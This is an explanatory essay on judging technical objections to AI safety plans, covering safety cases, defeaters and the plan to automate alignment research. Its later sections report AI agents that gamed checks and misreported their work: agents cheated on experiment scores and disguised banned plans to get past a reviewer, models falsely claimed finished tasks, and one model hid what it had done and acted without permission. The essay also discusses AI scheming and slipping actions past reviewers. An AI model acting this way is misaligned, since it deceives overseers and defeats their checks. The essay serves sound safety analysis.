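# How to judge technical objections to AI safety plans

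## Safety plans, technical objections and what a verdict on them decides

AI safety is the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or because a system acts in ways nobody wanted. Much of the field's work consists of safety plans, which are proposals for building or deploying an AI system without serious harm, with reasons why they should work. Some are research proposals for systems nobody has built yet. Others are working rules that managers at the companies making the most capable models use to decide whether to continue training a model or to release it.

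Most plans depend at some point on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A system that fails to do this is misaligned. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives subverting human oversight and seeking power as examples of misaligned goals, and says that researchers disagree about how likely current training methods are to produce such goals.

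Critics often object that a safety plan cannot work because a theorem rules it out, a proof is missing, or nobody knows how to carry out one of the steps. Some of these objections are right, some are wrong, and some are right about something the plan doesn't need.

### A plan as a chain of claims

Suppose a company wants to sell an assistant that reads and answers a customer's email, and wants to be sure that it will not hand passwords to strangers. Its plan might run like this:

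1. The company has trained the assistant to refuse requests for passwords.
2. If the training had failed, a test with 10,000 staged requests would reveal it.
3. Staff ran the test properly, on the version that customers will get, and saw no leak.
4. Any leaks too rare for the test to catch would do little enough damage to accept.

The conclusion that the assistant is safe to sell depends on all four claims. If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be only about a 66% chance that all four were true. Real claims are rarely independent, since a company that is careless about its test is probably careless elsewhere, but an argument that needs many claims can still be weak even when each is likely to be true. The second claim is especially open to objection at present. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann,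 2026) lists among the urgent problems how to evaluate a model that can tell when it is being tested and may hide what it would otherwise do.

Published plans have the same structure, with more steps. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as they stood in 2025, found that all three share an outline. The lab tests models for dangerous capabilities during development, and if a model has them, it adds safeguards until the risk is acceptable before deploying the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a longer plan from Google DeepMind, addresses misalignment in two ways. Researchers try to understand the reasons behind a system's actions, so that people can oversee it, and they harden the environments in which it acts. OpenAI has since moved to several layers of protection, described in its *Managing frontier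 AI risk* (2026). A plan that depends on every step fails if one step does, but a layered plan may survive the failure of one layer, provided that the same fault does not affect all of them.

When a developer writes out such reasoning for one system, the result is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. One objective in its worked illustration is to keep the yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The reader of a safety case presumes the system unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.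 A company's general safety policy is therefore not enough by itself, because the developer must also explain why following the policy keeps the risk acceptable.

The 2025 sketch by Buhl and colleagues shows what this looks like for a research plan. In the method called debate, two AI systems argue over an answer, a human judges the argument, and training rewards the systems accordingly. The sketch rests on four claims:

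- training has brought the debaters close to the point where neither could do better by playing differently;
- at that point their answers are wrong in at most a small fraction of cases;
- continued training keeps that fraction small during use;
- the setting can tolerate that many mistakes.

The authors do not think anyone could defend all this convincingly today. They wrote it down partly to find out which pieces are missing.

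Companies have recently started using safety cases too. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company prepares them before some training runs that it expects to make a model considerably more capable, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*. OpenAI also called safety cases an "aspirational north star", as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported, and conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

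### What makes an objection technical

A technical objection is a claim that a mathematical, computational or engineering fact makes a step of a safety plan fail. For example, someone might object that the assistant can recognise staged requests. Whether it can doesn't depend on what anyone wants from it, and experiments could largely settle the question. Philosophers call a fact that removes support from a step in this way a defeater, and exactly how it does so is a later question. Three other complaints are often mixed in with technical objections.

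One objection is that the plan has the wrong goal. An assistant that does exactly what its owner intends can still do harm if the owner is a fraudster. Altman raised a larger version of this worry in the same remarks, saying that one person, company or country in control of an extremely powerful system could impose its worldview on everyone else. Alignment could succeed completely without reducing that danger, so a proof that the alignment method works would not answer the objection.

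Another objection is that people will not follow the plan. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects competition to push companies into removing human supervisors once they no longer contribute, even if researchers have solved alignment "in every useful sense". Casper and Mindermann provide some support for this view. They report that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which suggests that weak incentives were a bigger cause than missing science.

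Another objection is that a safety plan needs too many resources. OpenAI extended its monitoring of models after a security incident in July 2026, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports an estimate that this adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Altman thinks slower progress is worth accepting, and people can disagree with him without disputing any technical fact. The objection becomes technical when no amount of resources would be enough. In theory, debaters with unlimited computing power can settle a very large class of questions for a judge with little time, but Buhl and colleagues say it is still unclear whether this holds for debaters with realistic limits, so more money may not solve the problem.

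### Five verdicts

Once the other complaints are out of the way, a judge of a technical objection has five verdicts to choose from.

The objection may be mistaken. A critic of the email plan might argue that 10,000 requests are too few to expose an assistant that leaks a password once in every thousand requests. The chance that such an assistant gets through the whole test without a leak is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, so the critic is wrong as long as the staged requests resemble real ones.

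An objection can also be correct without weakening this plan's argument for safety. The newest version of debate works only on questions where small changes in the debaters' starting probabilities do not greatly change the result, and a critic might well find questions where they do. Buhl and colleagues accept this and point out that the procedure then returns no answer, rather than a false one. If most useful questions were like that, the method would be of little use, but the argument for its safety would still hold.

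Sometimes the objection forces a change. OpenAI had relied heavily on sandboxing, which means running a model in a sealed-off computing environment. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It kept the sandboxes, cut its training systems off from the live internet and began to monitor its models in most settings, including all internal uses that involve tools. Its model releases are now slower as a result.

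A stronger objection blocks this plan. In September 2026 OpenAI gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz's post on thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that internal tests had shown the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it continued tasks without asking permission. No small repair would make that release acceptable. But the finding counted only against this candidate, not the wider programme, because OpenAI kept the underlying model and hopes to train new versions from it.

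Finally, an objection may block every plan for reaching a stated goal. Imagine an assistant that must always obey each of two managers. If the first manager orders it to send a letter and the second forbids it, no design can satisfy both. The goal has to be weakened so that the assistant need not always obey, or need not obey both managers. An impossibility theorem is a proof that a longer and less obvious list of conditions cannot all be met together.

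It is easy to go from "this plan is blocked" to "every plan is blocked". There seems to be no count of how often people make this mistake, but opportunities for it are common. For example, Anthropic says in a set of safety-case sketches that it is probably infeasible to guarantee mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world. This objection defeats a plan supported only by such a guarantee, but it doesn't rule out the weaker support Anthropic asks for in the next sentence, which is a clear, checkable argument, ideally with an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

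*UK AISI's Alignment Team*, a post on the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute, contains the sentence "No known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means roughly AI that matches people at most tasks. The sentence describes the current state of the art. Without the word "known", it would be a claim about every method that anyone will ever invent. The team treats the gaps in current methods as research problems to hand to specialists.

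Critics can also reject a whole method because of poor examples of it. Feakins and colleagues discuss critics who dismissed safety cases because they read British military rules as letting a developer stop testing once it has one convincing argument. Feakins and colleagues think this is a misreading, since engineers keep reassessing military equipment until it leaves service. They suspect that the critics may have based their idea of safety cases on the less thorough ones that AI researchers write.

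A critic who claims that every plan fails needs an argument that also covers plans nobody has thought of yet. A series of failed attempts doesn't provide one, though it may be a good reason for pessimism. Defenders make the opposite mistake when they treat a blocked plan as one that needs a change but never say what the change is. *All the lab's AI safety plans* criticizes OpenAI's 2025 framework for listing resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) as a safeguard without explaining how to achieve it, and calls this "a goal, not a plan".

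### Two errors, and the trouble with finding a judge

A judge who dismisses a sound objection may let developers build an unsafe system, while one who accepts an unsound objection rejects a plan that would have worked.

Objections are easy to dismiss when review is weak. Buhl and colleagues warn in their 2024 paper that reviewing a safety case takes subjective judgement, so inadequate cases might sometimes pass. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that has become a formality, confirming what its writers already believed. The presumption that a system is unsafe until someone argues otherwise is partly meant to prevent this.

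A catastrophe is far worse than a delay, but a judge who accepted almost any objection for that reason would reject most plans and their replacements too. For example, if wrongly dismissing an objection would do 99 times as much harm as wrongly accepting it, the judge would have to accept any objection with more than a 1% chance of being sound. The harm from accepting an unsound objection depends on what developers will do instead. If they will wait, it wastes time and money. If they will go ahead with a worse plan, it also leads to an unsafe system. Even waiting can hurt safety research. When OpenAI halted many of its research workloads in August 2026 until it could secure the systems they ran on, Help Net Security reported that safety and alignment work also had to move to the new systems, though OpenAI put it near the front of the queue.

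It is hard to settle who should judge a safety plan, because the people who understand it best have often built it. Buhl and colleagues observe that expertise in the most advanced AI is concentrated in the companies that develop it. Developers learn about their systems before anyone else, and some of what they know is hard to pass on even when the law requires them to share it. Several governments have set up institutes to narrow this gap in knowledge, but companies have mostly kept the final decision. Under the 2025 policies, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approved the deployment of higher-risk models, and an internal council at Google DeepMind approved safety cases.

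Outsiders may be unable to check a safety plan's figures. Around the start of December 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI published its own models' scores, but they come from internal code and third parties cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

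Builders stand to gain or lose money and reputation from the verdict. Critics can have a stake too, as rivals or as people who have publicly predicted failure, and an independent judge still needs to know how the system works. No single profession has all the expertise needed. Feakins and colleagues, who come to AI from safety engineering and law, found that AI researchers had supported a claim about cyberattacks with evidence but no argument connecting that evidence to the claim. A safety engineer notices that kind of gap at once, but might know much less about whether a language model can recognise when it is being tested.

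One proposed remedy is to place external evaluators inside AI companies with access comparable to that of employees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked the US Congress for this and for mandatory risk assessments, according to La Notizia's *Superintelligenza, OpenAI chiede limiti alle capacità dell'IA*.

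## How an objection defeats a step in a plan

Anyone judging a safety plan has to work out how an objection affects the step it targets. Safety engineers do this with the philosopher John Pollock's theory of defeaters.

Most reasons don't guarantee their conclusions. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock calls them prima facie reasons, which create a presumption that later information can remove. If a wall looks red, that is a good reason to think it is red. Someone who then learns that red lamps are shining on the wall loses that reason, but they haven't learned that the wall is white, because red walls look red under red lamps too. Pollock calls the information about the lamps an undercutting defeater. If the painter says that she painted the wall white, her statement is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the conclusion is false.

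Safety engineers add a third kind, the undermining defeater, which is a reason to think the evidence itself is bad. Suppose the company with the email assistant claims that the assistant doesn't give passwords to strangers, and its evidence is a test in which the assistant received 10,000 staged requests and leaked no passwords.

- A real message in which the assistant gave a stranger a password is a rebutting defeater, because it shows that the claim is false.
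- The discovery that staff tested last month's version is an undermining defeater, because the company has no result for the version it is selling.
- The discovery that the assistant recognises staged requests is an undercutting defeater. The result is accurate, but the assistant would have passed whether or not it leaks passwords to real strangers.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts doubts about an assurance case by whether they concern the claim, the evidence or the inference from the evidence to the claim.

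Different kinds of objection need different repairs. If the test was run on the wrong version, staff can rerun it on the right one. Rerunning it won't help if the assistant recognises tests, because it will pass again. A critic who has only undercut the test hasn't shown that the assistant leaks anything. Whether undercutting the test is enough to reject the plan depends on the standard of proof. On a worst-case standard, one plausible story of failure would be enough.

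A defeater can itself be defeated, and Koons (2021), in *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning*, sets out Pollock's rules for such cases. A conclusion is undefeated only if everything it directly rests on is undefeated and every defeater against it is defeated. So a single defeated premise defeats whatever depends on it, and a good answer to an objection restores the step completely. The rules also cover stalemates, such as when two auditors each produce evidence that the other faked a safety test. If nothing breaks the tie, both reports are "provisionally defeated", and nobody is entitled to rely on either.

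### Keeping a record of doubts

A safety case is one kind of assurance case, which engineers also use to argue for other properties of a system. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein address the problem that engineers have no agreed way to say how much confidence such a case deserves. They propose listing the reasons to doubt the case and removing them one at a time, an approach that became a method called eliminative argumentation. In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt". A line of argument ends when there is nothing left to doubt, for example when the conclusion only restates the premises.

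An objection can undercut even a step that rests on a mathematical proof. The Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) shows how to use a proof that a system has some property, and it raises an undercutting doubt about the proof's model of the system. If the model leaves out something the real system does, the proof can be correct even though the system lacks the property.

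The number of remaining doubts is a poor measure of safety. A team may have removed 19 of 20 doubts, but if the last is that the assistant recognises tests, it may behave differently outside them, and any doubts the team removed by testing may still stand. The team also can't be sure that its list is complete.

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby try to deal with doubts that nobody has raised. They want the people who build a case to search systematically for defeaters until they can be confident that the main claim is true and that no overlooked doubt would change the verdict. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), the method counters confirmation bias by having people write counterclaims, and sometimes whole cases for the opposite conclusion. Each doubt can then have its own small case that confirms or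 refutes it. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024) recommends keeping the doubts and their cases as documentation, so that later assessors can see what the developers worried about.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to the most capable AI systems. Under its strict rule, a safety case is incomplete and its main claim has no support until the team has dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Sometimes the best way to dismiss a defeater is to change the design. If the company takes away the assistant's access to passwords, it no longer matters whether the assistant can recognise staged requests. If neither evidence nor redesign removes a doubt, the team can accept it if it is small enough, and should record why. This is the rule's weak point, because a team in a hurry can call any awkward doubt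 residual. The paper also recommends having a way to handle new threats discovered after deployment, and addressing the most significant doubts first.

### The plan to automate alignment research

One plan that has attracted objections of every kind is to have AI systems research how to align more capable AI systems. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are among the plan's most thorough critics. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they call it a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Joe Carlsmith gives the fullest defence in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He argues that aligning a superintelligence may take a huge amount of work, and that AI may soon speed up the research that makes AI more capable. Alignment research could then fall too far behind if it still depends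 on human researchers, who are few and slow.

Carlsmith doesn't set the plan out as a list of premises, but his account of how it could fail, together with Bowkis and colleagues' paper, suggests six:

1. AI systems become able to do alignment research as well as the best human experts before any of them can escape human control.
2. People, with help from AI, can tell good alignment research from bad.
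3. The AI researchers don't sabotage their work or hold back their best ideas, or people can get good work out of them anyway.
4. People can combine the results into a correct judgement about whether the next system is safe.
5. There is enough time, computing power and staff to do the research before more capable systems arrive.
6. Research at this level is enough to solve the problem.

Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at making this work, though he worries that it could plausibly fail in several ways. Most of the dispute is about premises 2 and 3, but some critics also question premises 1 and 5.

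Carlsmith accepts premise 1 because he thinks an AI able to take control from humans would probably also be able to do top-level alignment research, since it would eventually have to align its own successors. Commenting on the essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader offered a rebutting defeater, arguing that a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's abilities would be better at seizing power than at alignment research. Carlsmith answered that this may be true for some range of abilities, but that it isn't the main case he has in mind. In the engineers' terms, he accepted a residual doubt without giving much reason to think it small.

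Another commenter argued that research into making AI more capable may be easier to automate than alignment research, because companies can measure progress in capabilities by revenue and can recover from a failure and try again. If this is right, premise 5 may be false, since capabilities will advance faster than alignment however hard people work on automating alignment research. Carlsmith largely agrees, and proposes changing the plan to also slow the development of more capable systems.

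### Can people check the work?

The claim that people can never tell good alignment research from bad is too strong, though it would rebut premise 2 if it were true. Carlsmith points out that much alignment research consists of experiments on AI models, and that scientists have a good record of judging experiments in fields such as biology and physics. Experiments on AI are also fast, and researchers can look inside the models. Some alignment research is even easier to judge because it only has to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on a task.

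Bowkis and colleagues defend a narrower objection, which is harder to answer. Some research tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement is systematically flawed on some of them. If developers train an AI on reviewers' approval of such work, they reward it for research that looks right. The AI's remaining errors will then mostly be ones that reviewers miss. This objection is an undercutting defeater because it means a reviewer's approval is no longer good evidence that the research is sound, even though the research may be fine.

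Bowkis and colleagues also expect AIs that do research to make strange mistakes. An AI might save a test for scheming (secretly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal) in a file named "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Few human researchers would do this, so few reviewers would look for it. Current models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own findings that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. Many such errors are easy to catch today, but the worry is about research where no simple test would expose them.

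Carlsmith replies first that the AI only has to match the best human experts, so people would not have to check superhuman research at this stage. His second reply is that people can examine how the AI produces its work as well as the work itself. A detective, for example, may believe a detailed alibi partly because the suspect doesn't seem able to invent one. Researchers could similarly train an AI on problems they can check and see whether it stays reliable on slightly harder ones, which would be some evidence about problems too hard for them to check. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can confirm whether the AI stays reliable on those problems without some way to judge its answers.

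### Mistakes in conceptual work

Carlsmith concedes most about what he calls conceptual research, where people can only think and argue about whether the work is good because neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle it. Philosophy is an example, and he thinks overall safety strategies and parts of every safety case are too. People have a much weaker record of agreeing on such questions. The objection that errors are hard to notice in conceptual research is also an undercutting defeater, aimed at premises 2 and 4. Thinking about an argument and finding no mistake is weak evidence that it is sound in a field where experts often think about the same argument and disagree.

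His answer is to automate the experimental research first and use it to find better ways of checking the rest. For example, researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people find the ones they had missed. Or they could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and test whether physicists from other specialities can use the AI to reproduce them. These are good experiments, but they don't fully meet the objection, because people can only plant the kinds of error they think of, and Bowkis and colleagues are worried about errors nobody has thought of.

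Critics on LessWrong doubted that experimental research is easy to separate from conceptual research. One had tried to find out how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters after their release, and found figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers. The commenter explained the difference by saying that one experiment rested on a false assumption and hadn't measured reabsorption at all, an error that takes conceptual thinking to find.

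Carlsmith replied that he defines conceptual research by how people can check it, whatever thinking goes into it. Once someone has suggested the explanation, an experiment can test it. The commenter's next point seems stronger. People can usually check an AI's claim that a paper is missing a key idea, but they can't check its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that developers would face the same difficulty in asking an AI for a better way to build AI models, so it doesn't make alignment special. But that only shows that other fields share the problem. Carlsmith notes in his essay that a mistake in capabilities research usually means a failed training run and another attempt, while a flaw in a safety case may leave no chance to try again.

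### What if the helpers are misaligned?

The objection to premise 3 is that the AIs doing the research may be scheming. They could sabotage alignment research or hold back good ideas. Clear proof that a particular system was scheming would rebut the claim that it can be trusted. The proof would also undermine the results the system had already produced, since nobody could accept its data without checking.

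Without such proof, the objection undercuts the evidence for premise 3, which is mostly good behaviour in tests. A schemer would behave well in tests too, so more tests of the same kind don't help, just as they don't help with an email assistant that recognises staged requests.

Carlsmith sees three ways around the problem of scheming. The first systems good enough for the work might not be schemers. In April 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were, though that is weak evidence about later ones. Developers might also detect and prevent scheming, perhaps by examining what happens inside the models. If neither works out, they might still get useful research from schemers by checking every result and blocking other ways the systems could do harm. Carlsmith finds this last option scary and thinks developers should first look for another plan, such as slowing down.

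Getting useful work from schemers also makes the plan depend entirely on premise 2. Reviewers would have to catch deliberate sabotage, and Carlsmith notes that human scientists built their good record without facing much sabotage. An objection to checking is therefore more serious if the helpers may be misaligned.

### The experiments of 2026

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI systems do alignment research when a number measures success. They studied ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent read what the others had tried, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes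 on one graphics processor, and received a score from a separate evaluator.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(score after training − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap. The agents worked on three to five benchmarks at a time, and their overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each. Uneven progress lowers this score. With two benchmarks, closing 81% of the gap on one and 1% on the other gives 9%, and a method that leaves any benchmark unchanged gets zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

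Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on an extra benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and did better in almost every comparison under Petri, a tool that tests a model's behaviour in simulated conversations. Twenty-eight researchers who had published on at least one of the failures spent up to eight hours each developing a total of 30 ideas for seven of the ten. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%.

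Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents. The humans submitted an idea without seeing how it did, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The result is still good evidence for premises 1 and 2 wherever researchers have a reliable metric to improve. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had already reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents beat human researchers on another measurable problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

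The experiment deliberately does not address the objection about conceptual work. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because benchmarks can show whether a fix works, so the experiment doesn't rely on the flawed human judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues. They later narrowed the paper's title to reflect this, adding "well-characterized" to the original *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. An undercutting doubt about the benchmarks also remains, because they are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

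There is less evidence for judging premise 3. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, for cheating. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer, and some did more than one of these. Each is an undermining defeater for the method's score, so Chen and colleagues discarded those methods. But the 39 include only the cheating that was caught, and the paper reports that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so we can learn little from the figure about a schemer.

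One smaller trial came closer to the real plan, in which AI systems help align their more capable successors. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the improved model reached an alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 was working towards a better score on Petri, which was also used to measure its success.

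Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same Opus 4.8 a different sort of task. It had to write papers on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for graphics processors and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

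The agents had done all the engineering without human help, but they lacked judgement. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their credit for model use unspent. They also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

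This result counts against premise 1 for the models tested. It doesn't show that later models will fail, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer ones, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. The test also covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The result is mildly encouraging for premise 2, since experts easily recognised bad work. But these experts had spent months on the same questions, and the faults were plain. The test doesn't show whether ordinary reviewers would catch subtle errors in research that looked good.

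The blog post *Alignment is not solved* gives the defenders' response to this kind of failure. If models lack research taste, people could let them try many things, filter the results and have them replicate the most interesting ones many times. Replication works well against lucky scores and careless measurements, but it doesn't help when an experiment measures the wrong thing, as with the neurotransmitters. The post also makes a more modest argument, that human researchers would get far more done if AI did all the engineering, even if they had to supply the taste themselves. The engineering done by Kirgis and colleagues' agents supports this argument.

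### What an objection does to a plan's chances

Suppose a plan has three independent steps, each with a 0.9 chance of working, and needs all three to work. The plan's chance of working is about 0.73. If an objection lowers one step's chance to 0.5, the plan's chance falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.41.

The developers respond by adding a fallback for that step, which has a 0.6 chance of working whether or not the original method works. The step now fails only if both methods fail, which has a chance of 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. The step therefore has a 0.8 chance of working, and the plan's chance of success rises to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65. The fallback has reversed three quarters of the drop caused by the objection, although nobody has refuted the objection.

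The calculation goes wrong if the methods tend to fail together. If the fallback fails whenever the original method does, the plan stays at 0.41. This could easily happen in automated research, where the obvious way to check an AI's work is to ask another AI. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Opus 4.8 proposed the methods and also read the code and confirmed suspected cheating. A blind spot in the model could have affected both jobs, which is one reason it mattered that they kept some of the test data out of the agents' reach.

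Dependence between the three main steps can raise the plan's chance of success. If all three rely on a single assumption that has a 0.9 chance of being true, and nothing else can go wrong, the plan has a 0.9 chance of success, not the 0.73 you would get by multiplying three independent chances of 0.9. A critic who splits a plan into many premises and multiplies their chances, without asking how they are connected, can make almost any plan look hopeless. Bloomfield and Rushby have argued that confidence in a safety case can't be reduced to a single measurement, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*. Figures like these can show how steps affect each other, but they shouldn't be used to grade the plan.

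Dependence does the most damage to premise 4. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers by AI systems, each with some evidence that the next system isn't scheming. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a judge starts with even odds, and that each paper's result is three times as likely if the system is honest as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of honesty are 59,049 to 1 (3^10). If all ten amount to the same piece of evidence, because they share one untested assumption about how AI systems work, the odds are only 3 to 1, which leaves a 25% chance that the system is scheming. Each paper may be correct about its own result, so their dependence is an undercutting defeater for the inference from the whole set.

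Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI researchers than with human ones, because copies of a model share their training and produce far more papers. They suggest using a Bayesian belief network, a type of diagram borrowed from Assurance 2.0, to record how the truth of each claim affects the probability of the others. The diagram can only include connections that people know about, and these connections can change. If the next system learned to interfere with its own training, the arguments in every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time.

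## How much a critic has to show

Suppose a critic of the email assistant points out that a stranger could hide an instruction in white text at the bottom of a message, and that the assistant might obey it and reply with a password. Nobody has seen the assistant do this, but the company's test doesn't rule it out. Does the company have to change its plan?

Under the worst-case standard, a critic needs only one plausible story of failure to reject a plan. The ordinary engineering standard also requires the critic to show that the failure is likely enough to matter, given the damage it would do.

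The engineering standard can be very strict. For example, a critic could defeat the safety case that limits the yearly chance of 1,000 deaths to one in ten million by finding a failure with a one-in-a-million chance, which most people would call far-fetched. Carlsmith also argued from likelihood in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He put rough probabilities on six premises, including that aligned AI will be much harder to build than misaligned AI that still looks attractive to use, and that some misaligned systems will seek power over people. Combining them gave about a 5% chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070, an estimate he raised in 2022. No engineer would accept a 5% chance of that. A critic using this standard still needs an estimate, but it can be rough.

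People who use the worst-case standard don't have to be pessimists. Paul Christiano, who has done much to develop it, guessed in a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure already accounts for the chance that alignment succeeds.

### Why assume the worst

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, defend the worst-case standard for their work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation. Their argument has roughly four steps:

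1. A safety method that works on AI about as capable as people may stop working soon after AI becomes more capable.
2. Researchers may get little warning of this, and too little time to invent another method.
3. They should therefore look for a method that works however capable the AI becomes and whatever it learns.
4. They have a realistic chance of finding one.

Optimists can reject the first two steps. Some expect simple training methods to keep working on very capable AI. Others expect weaker AI systems to help solve the problem in time, as in the plan to automate alignment research. Christiano and colleagues don't claim to refute either hope, but they would rather not depend on them.

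A different reply to the third step is that a method with a 95% chance of working is far better than nothing, and someone who rejects every imperfect method may end up with nothing. This is a good reply if a developer has to choose a method today. It is weaker against a researcher deciding what to work on, since looking for a better method doesn't stop anyone from using the imperfect one.

Many people doubt the fourth step, because any method seems bound to fail under some conditions. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance of solving his team's main problem in the worst case. He and his colleagues also think the worst case may be easier to work on than the realistic one, because they can try many methods on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* similarly argued that the worst case is the second-simplest assumption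 anyone can make, after the assumption that the problem never comes up.

Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a similar standard from computer security. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a security professional called Coral divides the security mindset into two parts. Many programmers who can imagine adversaries have the easier part, which she calls "ordinary paranoia". She warns that people who have only this part can overestimate how safe they are.

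If an AI is trying to cause a disaster, a critic of the safety plan only needs to show that some action would cause one without reviewers noticing, and that the AI could find that action. Suppose one in 1,000 of the actions open to the AI is like this. If the AI chooses actions for unrelated reasons, each choice has about a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster. If it is looking for such an action and is good at finding one, the chance is close to 1.

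The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris agrees with Yudkowsky about adversaries, but he argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) that people often confuse this reason for assuming the worst with others. For example, a misaligned AI may be looking for a way past its reviewers, but training isn't designed to produce a misaligned AI. The usual training method, gradient descent, adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its errors. If misaligned models are rare among those that training could produce, developers probably won't get one. A critic who says that such models exist therefore still has to show how common they are.

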